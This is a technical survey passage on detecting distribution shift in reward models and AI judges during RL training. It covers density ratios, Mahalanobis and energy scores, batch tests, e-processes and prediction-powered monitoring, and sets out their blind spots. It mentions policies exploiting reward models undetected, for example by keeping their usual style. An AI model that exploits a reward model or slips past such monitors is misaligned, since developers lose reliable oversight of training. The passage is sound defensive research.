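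The two papers still disagree about why the image models failed. Le Lan and Dinh assume that every input has nonzero density under the true distribution. They say Zhang and colleagues assume instead that normal and foreign inputs never overlap. A correct model would then give every foreign input zero density, so only estimation error could explain the failure. Le Lan and Dinh's assumption seems more realistic for a labeller, because a policy's new responses often resemble something in the old data. *Resultant* (2024), a later paper on unsupervised detection, still calls the failure of likelihood unresolved.

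The conversion argument doesn't apply directly to text, because a sequence of tokens has a probability rather than a density. Le Lan and Dinh point out that some choices are still arbitrary, such as how to split text into tokens. Many text detectors also convert each text into continuous numbers first, so the densities they estimate depend on the representation, as the theorem describes.

### A density ratio from a classifier

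Once a developer has a batch of new inputs, there is no need to guess what the foreign data look like. The developer can label every old input 0 and every new input 1, and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier outputs a probability s(x) that x is new, then

q(x) / p(x) = s(x) / (1 − s(x)).

If the classifier gives an input a 0.8 probability of being new, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, so such inputs are about four times as common in the new data as in the old. When the samples differ in size, the developer multiplies this ratio by the number of old inputs divided by the number of new ones. With 9,000 old inputs and 1,000 new ones, an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 36. The ratio is only as accurate as the classifier's probabilities, which can be overconfident.

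Ackermann and colleagues could calculate this ratio from the two policies. There is no such formula for user prompts, but a classifier is a practical substitute. It needs unlabelled samples from both periods, and the developer has to retrain it for each new period.

The classifier also provides a test for shift. The developer trains it on half of the data and measures its accuracy on the other half. If old and new inputs have the same distribution, the classifier can only guess. An accuracy of 60% on 20 held-out inputs is weak evidence of shift, since guessing does at least that well 25% of the time. On 100 inputs, that probability falls to 2.8%.

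### Distances in embedding space

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from an input, so that inputs the network treats as similar get similar lists. Let z be the embedding of a new response, μ the average embedding in the reference sample, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

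D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

With two uncorrelated dimensions, a mean of (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25, the squared Mahalanobis distance simplifies to D² = z₁²/4 + z₂²/0.25. The points (2, 1) and (1, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of √5, or about 2.24, from the mean.

| Point | Calculation | D² | p-value | Flagged at 0.01? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 4/4 + 1/0.25 | 5 | 0.08 | No |
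| (1, 2) | 1/4 + 4/0.25 | 16.25 | 0.0003 | Yes |

The second point is unusual because it lies four standard deviations from the mean in a dimension that hardly varies. If the reference embeddings are normally distributed, D² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per dimension. In two dimensions the p-value is exp(−D²/2), so a threshold of 0.01 corresponds to D² = 9.21.

The threshold rises with the number of dimensions. With 1,024 dimensions, a typical size for text embeddings, the average D² of normal inputs is 1,024 and the 0.01 threshold is about 1,132. Real embeddings only approximately follow a bell curve, so setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of held-out reference data is safer. Either way, the detector flags about 1% of normal inputs, or about 1,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives 100,000 normal requests a day.

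Scoring a new response takes one embedding and one matrix calculation. Estimating the covariance matrix Σ takes more data, because in 1,024 dimensions it has 524,800 distinct entries. With fewer reference examples than dimensions, the estimated Σ has no inverse, so the formula doesn't work without some adjustment.

The nearest-neighbour method does not assume a bell curve and measures the distance from z to its k-th closest reference embedding. This works better when the reference data form separate clusters, such as coding questions and recipes, because a Mahalanobis detector with one overall mean could classify a point halfway between the clusters as normal. However, the developer has to store and search the reference embeddings, which amount to about 41 million numbers for 40,000 texts in 1,024 dimensions.

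Under a Gaussian, log p(z) equals −D²/2 plus a constant, where D is the Mahalanobis distance from z to the mean. The distance therefore shares some of likelihood's dependence on how inputs are represented. Rescaling or rotating the embedding space leaves D² unchanged, but a nonlinear transformation can change which inputs look unusual. A detector that flags only large distances also misses inputs that are too close to the mean, which are atypical in high dimensions.

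Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier learns only the features that help it separate its own classes, so its embeddings may lack the features that would reveal a foreign input. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs, and then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. The same could happen with a reward model's embeddings. If the annotators' comparisons never depended on whether a citation was real, training did not require the reward model to learn the difference, and the embeddings of responses with invented citations could look just like those of its training data.

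Using too many features can also weaken detection. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful combinations of dimensions improved the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best combinations differed between foreign datasets, and choosing them for one dataset made detection of the others worse. A developer therefore can't choose them in advance without knowing what the shift will look like.

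### Tests on whole batches

A small change in every response can be invisible one response at a time and obvious in a thousand. Two-sample tests compare a batch of new inputs with a batch of old ones and ask whether both could come from the same distribution. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) does this with a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 for distant ones. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

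MMD² = average k(old, old′) + average k(new, new′) − 2 × average k(old, new).

If the average similarity is 0.60 between two old responses, 0.70 between two new ones and 0.50 between an old and a new one, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.30. It is zero on average when both samples come from the same distribution. To get a p-value, the developer shuffles the "old" and "new" tags many times and calculates the fraction of shuffles that give an MMD² of at least 0.30.

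MMD needs no labels and no trained model except the embedding model, but it compares every pair of examples within and between the two batches. That is about 2 million pairs for batches of 1,000 and about 200 million for batches of 10,000.

An alternative that needs less compute is to test each dimension separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap is 0.2, for example, at a point where 50% of old values but only 30% of new ones fall below it. Running many tests raises the chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 dimensions and an overall level of 0.05, at least one dimension must have a p-value below about 0.0016 to indicate a shift.

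The best-known early comparison of these methods is *Failing Loudly*, by Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018). They simulated shifts in handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class and so on. They varied the strength of the shift, the share of affected images and the number of new samples, and repeated each test on five random splits of the data. The significance level was 0.05. The share of simulated shifts that each method detected was:

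| Method | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Chi-squared test on the same classifier's final choices | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate old from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Rabanser and colleagues ran MMD on no more than 1,000 new samples because it requires too much computation. The classifier trained to separate old samples from new ones did poorly with few samples because it needs data to learn from, but it narrowed the gap with more.

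The theory of Lipton and colleagues covers label shift, but the image classifier's probabilities worked best under other kinds of shift too. They were also much more informative than its final choices. A developer with an AI judge should therefore log each verdict with its probability, if the judge provides one. A reward model gives only one number per response to test, so it may not do as well as a classifier with ten classes.

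A sample of 100 was enough to detect strong shifts in 82% of cases and weak shifts in 14%. The share of affected images also mattered. When only 10% of the images had changed, the best method detected the shift in 25% of cases with 100 samples and 66% with 10,000. The early stage of a reward exploit is similar, because only a few responses contain the exploit. An average over the batch can hide those responses, while a detector that scores each response might find them.

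Some of the detected shifts were harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues trained an image classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on photographs from another, the tests found a clear difference, but the classifier remained accurate. The tests also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of handwritten digits (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁰), apparently because the sixes lean slightly differently. In reinforcement learning, tests on large enough batches will eventually detect harmless shifts in healthy runs too.

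To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, Rabanser and colleagues took the inputs that the old-versus-new classifier most confidently classified as new, obtained their true labels, and checked the original model's accuracy on them. This required labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the samples. For a reward model, the equivalent is to send the most unfamiliar responses to careful raters.

### Text detectors in 2026

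Rabanser and colleagues tested only images and left language to future work. Text adds a problem because a language model produces one embedding per token, but Mahalanobis distance needs one per text. A common solution is to average the token embeddings, but Hofmann and colleagues show that this can hide a shift. In their two-token example, normal texts have token embeddings near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and shifted texts have them near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both kinds average to (0, 0), so the distance between the averages is zero.

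Their method, AP-OOD, replaces the plain average with attention pooling, a weighted average whose weights depend on the tokens. For a learned direction w, each token embedding z gets a weight proportional to exp(β wᵀz), where β controls how uneven the weights are. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the first normal token gets 98% of the weight, and the pooled value in the direction of w is 1.93. The pooled value for the shifted text is 0, so the squared distance between the two values is about 3.7. AP-OOD sums such distances over several learned directions. If β is zero and there are as many directions as dimensions, it becomes ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

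Training requires only normal texts, although the method can also use examples of shifted ones. In the main test without such examples, Hofmann and colleagues used the BBC summariser and four foreign sources: two news collections, Reddit posts and chat dialogues. They set each detector to pass 95% of normal inputs and measured how many foreign inputs also passed:

| Detector | CNN and Daily Mail articles missed | Average missed, four sources | Average AUROC |
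|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 99.4% | 60.6% | 80.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 92.2% | 39.7% | 88.4% |
| Deep SVDD, a learned boundary around normal data | 74.2% | 27.8% | 91.6% |
| AP-OOD | 12.9% | 4.7% | 98.9% |

Mahalanobis distance has a respectable average AUROC but misses nine in ten articles from the most similar source. Developers should therefore check the miss rate at a realistic threshold, especially for subtle shifts. AP-OOD's advantage also depends on the task. It was small in English–French translation, where AP-OOD's miss rate was 70.4%, compared with 77.1% for the best earlier method.

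Relative Mahalanobis distance applies the idea of a likelihood ratio to embeddings. It subtracts the squared distance to a broad background distribution from the squared distance to the reference distribution. Suppose one response has squared distances of 40 to the reference and 35 to the background, and another has 30 and 10. Plain distance ranks the first as more unusual, but the relative distances are 5 and 20, so relative distance ranks the second as more unusual. The first response is far from both distributions, while the second is fairly typical of the background text but not of the reference. Li and colleagues object that the method still estimates its covariances from normal data alone, so it can't identify which dimensions will reveal a particular shift.

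*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies typicality to text to block harmful prompts. The reference sample is about 40,000 safe prompts from three public collections of instructions. In a preliminary check on 10,000 safe texts with 1,024-dimensional embeddings, distances from the mean were close to those expected under a Gaussian distribution, and most texts lay in a thin shell around the mean. Mahalanobis distance separated these texts from 2,000 toxic ones with an AUROC of 94.4%, compared with 73.3% for Euclidean distance.

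The full detector, T3, embeds each prompt with three different models and computes four neighbourhood measures from each embedding. A text's neighbourhood is the smallest ball around it that contains its k nearest neighbours. Two measures are whether the new prompt falls inside any safe prompt's neighbourhood and how many it falls inside. The other two are whether the new prompt's own neighbourhood contains any safe prompts and what share of all safe prompts it contains. T3 then fits a model to these twelve numbers for safe prompts and flags unusual combinations. A new prompt's score can change with its batch, because its neighbourhood depends on the other new prompts.

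On OffensEval, a collection of offensive posts, T3 wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts at the threshold that caught 95% of harmful ones, while the best competing method flagged 75.2%. On a hate speech collection, the rates were 3.5% and 61.7%. These rates are called FPR95, which counts false alarms in *Trust the Typical* (Ganguly and colleagues) but misses in *AP-OOD* (Hofmann and colleagues). Using T3 to check a response every 20 tokens during generation added less than 6% to the running time.

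The comparison makes harmful prompts easier to detect than they would be in practice. The safe examples came from the instruction collections and the harmful ones from other sources such as social media, so the detector could succeed partly by picking up differences in writing style. That would be useful for detecting covariate shift, but it makes the result weaker evidence that T3 detects harm. A detector that relies on style could miss a policy that exploits a reward model, since the policy could keep writing in the usual style while its answers get worse.

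In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) tested the link between unusual outputs and errors more directly. They checked whether higher scores on 46 uncertainty measures went with unsupported statements, using four tasks and three language models. The measures included perplexity-like scores and Mahalanobis distances, which were fitted on 1,000 examples per task. The association was often weak and varied widely between tasks and models, and a measure that ranked high in one setting could rank low in another. All three models date from 2023 and have 13 billion parameters or fewer, so the rankings may not carry over to current models. Before using such a score as a warning about a labeller, a developer would need to check it against trusted labels on the labeller's own task.

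## Theory: repeated tests on a stream of labels

During a training run, trusted labels arrive a few at a time, and a developer will want to check for a shift after each batch. Ordinary significance tests don't account for these repeated checks. A single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm. Over 20 independent batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

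The false-alarm rate still climbs when each test is rerun on all the data so far, though more slowly than if each test used only new data, because the tests overlap. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) simulated 1,000 sequences of yes-or-no outcomes and kept recalculating a standard confidence bound with a 10% error rate. The share of sequences in which the bound had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) reran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate on a rolling window after every new score from an unchanged AI judge, and 75% of the streams produced a false alarm.

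The Bonferroni correction is one remedy, and it can divide the allowed error unequally among the looks. If the first look gets half of the 5%, the second a quarter and so on, the tenth gets only 0.005%. If the kth look's share is instead proportional to 1/k², the tenth gets 0.03%. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that both schemes gave looser bounds than the betting method described below, because the schemes don't account for how much consecutive looks have in common.

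### Control charts and the Page–Hinkley detector

Factory engineers dealt with repeated testing long before machine learning. The simplest control chart raises an alarm when a measurement lies more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. JMP, a maker of statistics software, gives the false-alarm probability as 0.0027 per point, or one false alarm every 370 points on average. Over 1,000 points, the chance of at least one false alarm is 93%. Engineers accept that false alarms will occur and judge charts by their average run length, the mean number of points before an alarm.

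A chart of single points is slow to detect small, lasting changes. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds them up. In the form given in the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, the sum for upward changes is

Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k),

where yᵢ is the latest deviation from the normal mean, in standard deviations, and k is a slack that absorbs ordinary noise. The best slack is half the shift that the engineer wants to detect, according to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, so each point after the change adds 0.5 on average and the sum reaches a threshold of 5 after about ten points. The three-sigma chart would need about 44.

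The Page–Hinkley detector is related to CUSUM and is used for streams whose normal mean is unknown. As Alencar, Cassales and colleagues describe it in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, the detector subtracts the average so far and a slack term from each new value, adds the result to a running total, and raises an alarm when the total exceeds its past minimum by more than a threshold.

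The developer has to choose these settings. CapyMOA, a software library for data streams, defaults to a slack of 0.005 and a threshold of 50. If a labeller's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, each trusted label adds at most about 0.095 to the test statistic on average, so an alarm takes roughly 500 labels or more. Many projects have fewer than that. A lower threshold needs fewer labels but causes more false alarms. Li used 60 separate streams in which the judge had not changed to set a threshold at which about 10% of such streams would trigger an alarm. That calibration holds only for streams of the same length and with similar noise. Lu, Lu and colleagues observe in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that developers usually fix the threshold once, although it strongly affects the performance of the model that adapts to the alarms.

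### Betting that the judge has changed

An e-process needs no such calibration. It works like a betting account that starts at 1. Before each trusted label arrives, the developer bets that the judge has changed, then multiplies the account by a factor that depends on the result. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the account cannot grow on average, so steady growth is evidence of a change.

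Ville's inequality, from 1939, makes this precise. If nothing has changed,

P(the account ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose that an unchanged judge's account reached 100 in more than 1% of cases. A gambler who stopped when it reached 100 would then finish, on average, with more than the 1 they started with, which is impossible when every bet is fair. The bound covers all rounds together, so it still holds when the tester checks the account repeatedly. *CELEUS* (2026) states, for the evaluation of language models, that a tester who rejects "no change" once the account reaches 1/α has at most a probability α of ever doing so wrongly.

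Li applies this to an anchor set, a fixed collection of items with trusted labels that the current judge re-scores at intervals. With all scores between 0 and 1, the rescaled gap is

g = (judge's score − trusted label + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 means that the two agree. If g₀ is the average gap before monitoring starts, each re-scored item multiplies the account by

1 + λ(g₀ − g),

where λ is the size of a bet that the judge has become harsher. The developer can set λ from past results but not from the current one.

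Suppose the gap falls from 0.5 to 0.4, which means that the judge now scores 0.2 lower relative to the trusted labels. With a bet of 1, each label multiplies the account by 1 + 1 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 1.1. The account passes 100 after 49 labels, since 1.1⁴⁸ is 97 and 1.1⁴⁹ is 107. If one item in five has a trusted label, that takes 245 items. A stricter limit on false alarms lengthens the delay:

| Allowed chance of ever raising a false alarm | Threshold | Trusted labels needed | Items, at one label in five |
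|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 25 | 125 |
| 5% | 20 | 32 | 160 |
| 1% | 100 | 49 | 245 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 73 | 365 |

Monitoring several things at once also raises the threshold. Li keeps one account for each criterion and direction of change, so five criteria need ten accounts. Holding the overall false-alarm rate at 10% then requires a threshold of 100 for each account.

Real gaps vary, which slows the account's growth. If half the gaps are 0.1 and half are 0.7, the average is still 0.4, but the factors are 1.4 and 0.8. Two labels then multiply the account by 1.12 instead of 1.21, and it takes about 82 labels to reach 100. Doubling the bet to 2 changes the factors to 1.8 and 0.6 and raises the number of labels needed to about 120. Li's rule divides the average past deviation from g₀ by the average squared deviation, which gives a bet of 1 in this example. He also caps the bet so that the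 account can't become negative. With g₀ at 0.5, the cap is 2, and a single gap of 1 at that bet would reduce the account to zero permanently.

Bets placed before the change can lose money too. In the noise-free example, an account that has dropped to 0.5 by the time the judge changes needs 56 labels to reach its threshold instead of 49. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe opening a new account at every step and raising an alarm when any account reaches its threshold. This weakens the guarantee. With α at 1%, the average time to a false alarm is at least 100 labels, so a long run will probably have some false alarms.

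Ville's inequality also requires the bets to be exactly fair, so the developer has to know how the labels behave when nothing has changed. Li knows g₀ exactly because the original judge scored every anchor. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a monitor that has to estimate the distribution of scores under normal conditions from calibration data, so its guarantee holds only with high probability over the choice of that data.

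### Alarms only for harmful shifts

An anchor set reveals when a judge has changed, but it contains none of the policy's new responses. Checking a frozen labeller on those responses therefore requires new trusted labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor with such labels should not raise alarms for harmless shifts, because unnecessary alarms delay deployment and make it more expensive.

They test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance that the developer chooses:

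no alarm needed: R_new ≤ R_old + tolerance.

The developer first calculates an upper confidence bound on the old error rate from held-out labelled data. After each new label or batch, the developer updates a lower confidence bound on the new error rate. This second bound comes from a confidence sequence, which is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with a stated probability. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any kind of shift, as long as the examples are independent and the measure of error is bounded.

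For example, suppose a labeller was wrong on 10% of 1,000 held-out items. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, the upper bound for a sample of that size was about 2.5 percentage points above the estimate. With that margin and a tolerance of 5 points, the test raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the new error rate is above about 17.5%. It will usually miss a rise to 16%, however many new labels arrive, even though a 6-point rise exceeds the tolerance. More held-out labels would bring the alarm threshold closer to 15%.

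One experiment with handwritten digits set the tolerance at 10 points and distorted the images in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently triggered the alarm, although this looks like the mildest distortion to a person. In another experiment, a model gave a set of possible labels for each photograph, and the test checked how often the set contained the right one. Of the three levels of artificial fog added to the photographs, only the thickest consistently triggered the alarm.

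The conformal test martingale, an existing betting method, tests for any departure from identically distributed data. In simulations with gradual drift, it behaved much the same whether the drift was harmless or harmful, and it detected only sharp changes consistently. Its accumulated winnings can shrink after a while, as the new distribution makes up more of the data it uses for comparison.

When conditions change over time, the harmful-shift test can be slow to detect a rise in errors because it tracks the average error since monitoring began. If a labeller is wrong 10% of the time for 1,000 trusted labels and 30% of the time afterwards, the average takes another 600 labels to reach 17.5%. A developer can shorten the delay by restarting the test periodically, but this creates more chances for a false alarm.

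If the developer monitors the labeller's error rate, the alarm can come before the policy has learned much from the bad labels. A test that tracks the policy's own quality can't have a positive lead time, because it can only detect a fall that has already happened. Podkopaev and Ramdas studied classifiers that had finished training, so their experiments don't measure lead time.

### Prediction-powered risk monitoring

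Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a second model label many items cheaply and uses a few trusted labels to correct its bias. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, built this into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. At each step, their estimate of the error rate is

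R̂ = η × (error by cheap labels on unlabelled items) + (error by trusted labels on labelled items) − η × (error by cheap labels on labelled items).

Suppose a second model disagrees with a judge on 12% of 1,500 responses. On another 100 responses with trusted labels, the judge is wrong on 20% and the second model disagrees with it on 14%. With η = 1, the estimate of the judge's error rate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18%. The small sample seems to contain slightly more than its share of difficult responses, and the estimate corrects for that. With η = 0, the method ignores the second model's labels and gives 20%.

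The estimate is unbiased no matter how inaccurate the second model is, because that model's errors affect the first and last terms equally on average. This requires the labelled and unlabelled items to come from the same distribution, and the developer has to choose η using only earlier data. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen limit.

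Their experiments used one trusted label and 15 unlabelled items per step, with a false-alarm limit of 25%:

| Task | True error passes the limit | Alarm with cheap and trusted labels | Alarm with trusted labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with increasing noise | Step 600 | About step 760 | About step 800 |
| Language model given harder questions | Step 280 | About step 500 | About step 530 |

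The cheap labels therefore saved 40 trusted labels and shortened the delay by 20% in the first task, and saved 30 and shortened it by 12% in the second. A method that used no trusted labels during monitoring never raised an alarm in the photograph task. For the language model, better cheap labels brought the alarm earlier, at step 450 on average with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

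These savings are modest, and a 25% limit is generous. In Zhang and colleagues' approximation for a constant shift, the delay is proportional to log(1/δ), where δ is the part of the limit reserved for the new data. They set δ at 0.2, so lowering it to 0.01 would nearly triple the delay.

Cheap labels can also slow detection. With η = 1, a single estimate can fall anywhere between −1 and 2 instead of between 0 and 1, so the confidence bound has to allow for the wider range. When the second model was inaccurate, using a fixed η could do worse than using trusted labels alone. Adjusting η to recent data made the method perform about as well as trusted labels alone. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) cites a more general result that this kind of correction saves at most half of the trusted labels when the judge is no more accurate than the model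 it evaluates.

### Selective and late labels

Developers often send raters the items that look most doubtful, which biases a simple average of the errors they find. Suppose a judge is confident about 80% of items and wrong on 5% of them, and unsure about the other 20% and wrong on 30% of those. Its overall error rate is 10%. If raters check 10% of the confident items and 60% of the unsure ones, 1,000 items yield 200 trusted labels and 40 errors, an apparent error rate of 20%. A monitor could therefore raise an alarm because the team changed how it picks items, even if the judge was as accurate as before.

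Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by dividing each result by the chance that raters check that item. The 4 errors among confident items count as 4 / 0.1 = 40, and the 36 among unsure items count as 36 / 0.6 = 60. That makes 100 errors in 1,000 items, or 10%. Like the reweighting for covariate shift, the method fails for kinds of items that raters never check, and its estimates are noisy when the weights are large.

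With this correction, selective checking can save labels. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, sent raters more of the items whose human labels were hard to predict. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, they needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best competing method needed about 1,100. However, they assume that the data don't change over time, so their result shows a saving for measuring a fixed quantity, not for detecting a shift.

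Late labels are harder to handle because weighting can't replace a label that hasn't arrived. In a simulated stream with four abrupt changes, Alencar and colleagues found that delayed labels disrupted a standard drift detector and lengthened the model's recovery after each change. If each trusted label in the 49-label example arrives 2,000 items late, the alarm comes 2,245 items after the change instead of 245. At 64 responses per training step, that is about 35 steps instead of 4. A weekly human audit could easily take longer than the whole training run. Anchor sets avoid the delay because their trusted labels already exist.

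Zhang and colleagues also tested a stream with trusted labels at only some steps. At the other steps, they used a bound calculated from unlabelled data, and they detected the shift sooner than with trusted labels alone. But the bound depends on an assumption about how often the substitute signal is wrong, and a developer can't check that assumption without the missing labels.

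## Experiments: fixed reward models given altered inputs

The simplest way to test a shift detector on a reward model is to freeze the model and alter its inputs. The experimenter then knows which inputs have shifted and can count the detector's misses and false alarms. If the alterations don't change people's preferences, the experimenter can also use the original labels to measure how much accuracy the model has lost.

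LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, ran an early experiment of this kind. They used a reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the language model DeBERTa, and tested it on Summarize From Feedback, a collection of human choices between two summaries of the same text. The model's training data were similar and in English. Translation software then turned the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German or Spanish. Averaged over the three languages, the results were:

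| Translated text | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5 points |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8 points |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0 points |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8 points |

Translating the responses cost 6.6 points of accuracy, compared with 2 points for the prompts. Some of this loss may be the translator's fault, because a clumsy translation can spoil the better summary. (Liu and colleagues attribute the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from the translation test.)

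A second test varied the size of the shift. LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, raising the probability in steps, and repeated the test ten times. At 25%, a question about a troubled relationship included the words "whether this juryman vasty relationship can be trombidiid or not". Accuracy fell as the noise increased, again mainly when the noise was in the responses. Even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected. The model may have judged summaries largely by how they read, without closely comparing them with the original text.

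### Why calibration is worst after a mild shift

A reward model's confidence in a choice is the Bradley–Terry probability of the response it prefers. A well-calibrated model is right about 73% of the time when its confidence is 73%. To measure calibration error, LeVine and colleagues sorted the choices into ten confidence ranges, calculated the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more choices.

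As the noise in the responses increased, the calibration error first rose and then fell. Accuracy initially dropped faster than confidence. Under heavy noise, confidence dropped sharply, closing the gap with accuracy, and calibration became better than on normal text.

The translation results resemble those for light noise affecting about 15% of words. If the model was overconfident in every confidence range, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On that assumption, translating the responses lowered average confidence by about 1 point, from 86.8% to 85.7%, while accuracy fell by 6.6 points.

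A likely explanation is that confidence depends only on the gap between the two rewards. A slightly damaged summary keeps most of the wording and structure that the model learned to reward, so the gap can stay wide even when it no longer reflects quality. Heavy noise destroys those features in both summaries, which brings the rewards closer together and pushes confidence toward 50%. A model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but it can't tell which summary is better. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original preferences still apply to such garbled text.

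A monitor that triggers when confidence falls will therefore tend to miss the mild shifts that an early warning has to catch.

### The energy score

LeVine and colleagues also adapted a detector from image classification. For two responses with rewards r₀ and r₁, the energy score is

S = −log(exp(r₀) + exp(r₁)),

and a higher score means a more unusual input. Rewards of 2.0 and 1.0 give −2.3, while rewards of 0 and −1.0 give −0.3. The larger reward dominates the sum, so S is always within 0.7 of that reward with its sign reversed. In effect, the alarm sounds when neither response gets a high reward.

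The score requires only the model's outputs. Density estimates and embedding distances need its internal states or its training data, which developers don't always release. The energy score also detected word noise better than the model's confidence did. Its results on the translated text were:

| Translated text | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63.1% | 71.5% |
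| Responses | 72.8% | 71.5% |
| Both | 77.1% | 60.2% |

An alarm with these error rates would be unusable on single pairs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs contain translated responses. A threshold that catches 95 of them also flags about 7,100 normal pairs, so only about one in 75 flagged pairs contains a translated response. LeVine and colleagues don't define the rate, so it could instead count misses, as in *AP-OOD*. The alarm would then flag 5% of normal pairs and miss 71% of the translated ones, which is hardly better.

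### The level of the rewards

The energy score depends on the absolute level of the rewards, which pairwise training does not determine. Adding 100 to every reward would not change any preference but would lower every energy score by 100, so a threshold set before retraining may be wrong afterwards.

*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a more serious version of the problem. Even with unlimited comparisons, training doesn't determine the constant added to each prompt's scores. A reward model could score every answer to a legal question 3 points lower than a similar answer to a cooking question and still correctly rank every pair of answers to the same question. The energy score would then flag legal questions as unusual, no matter how many were in the training data.

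Reward levels do vary like this between languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four reward models professional translations of the same prompts and responses in 23 languages. English received the lowest average reward, and rewards tended to be higher in languages with less text on the web (rank correlation −0.81). An energy alarm on these models would therefore tend to flag English first. The models also tended to give higher rewards to text that was harder to predict, contrary to the assumption behind the energy score.

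Accuracy tests would not reveal this, because the models mostly ranked more than 90% of pairs correctly in every language. Skywork-LLaMA-8B, for example, was 93% accurate on English safety questions and 87% on Ukrainian ones. With a single threshold for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment, translated text tended to get lower rewards, so a developer can't know in advance whether a change of language will raise or lower them.

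Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring uncertainty about a comparison instead of a single response. Their model reads both responses together and estimates the difference in reward, so any constant that depends only on the prompt cancels out. It bases its uncertainty on how far the pair is from its training pairs in embedding space. This uncertainty was higher on average on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on the model's own data, and the model made more mistakes on pairs where it was higher. However, the method changes how the reward model is built and trained, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished model.

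### What batching buys

Averaging energy scores over many pairs gives a much clearer signal than looking at one pair at a time. Suppose the scores of normal and shifted pairs follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. The distance between the two means, in standard deviations, is then

d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. An AUROC of 73% gives d = 1.414 × 0.613, or about 0.87. The assumption is only roughly right, since it predicts a false-positive rate of 78% at 95% detection, while LeVine and colleagues measured 71%.

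The average of n scores has a standard error of 1/√n standard deviations, which is 0.14 for 50 pairs. If all 50 have shifted responses, their average lies about six standard errors from normal, which is a clear signal. If only a share s of the pairs has shifted, the difference in means shrinks to 0.87 × s. Three standard errors then require

n = (3 / (0.87 × s))²,

or about 4,800 pairs when s is 5%. The same calculation for all three kinds of translation gives:

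| Shifted text | AUROC | Pairs needed if all have shifted | If 20% have shifted | If 5% have shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 63% | 41 | 1,020 | 16,300 |
| Responses | 73% | 12 | 300 | 4,800 |
| Both | 77% | 9 | 210 | 3,300 |

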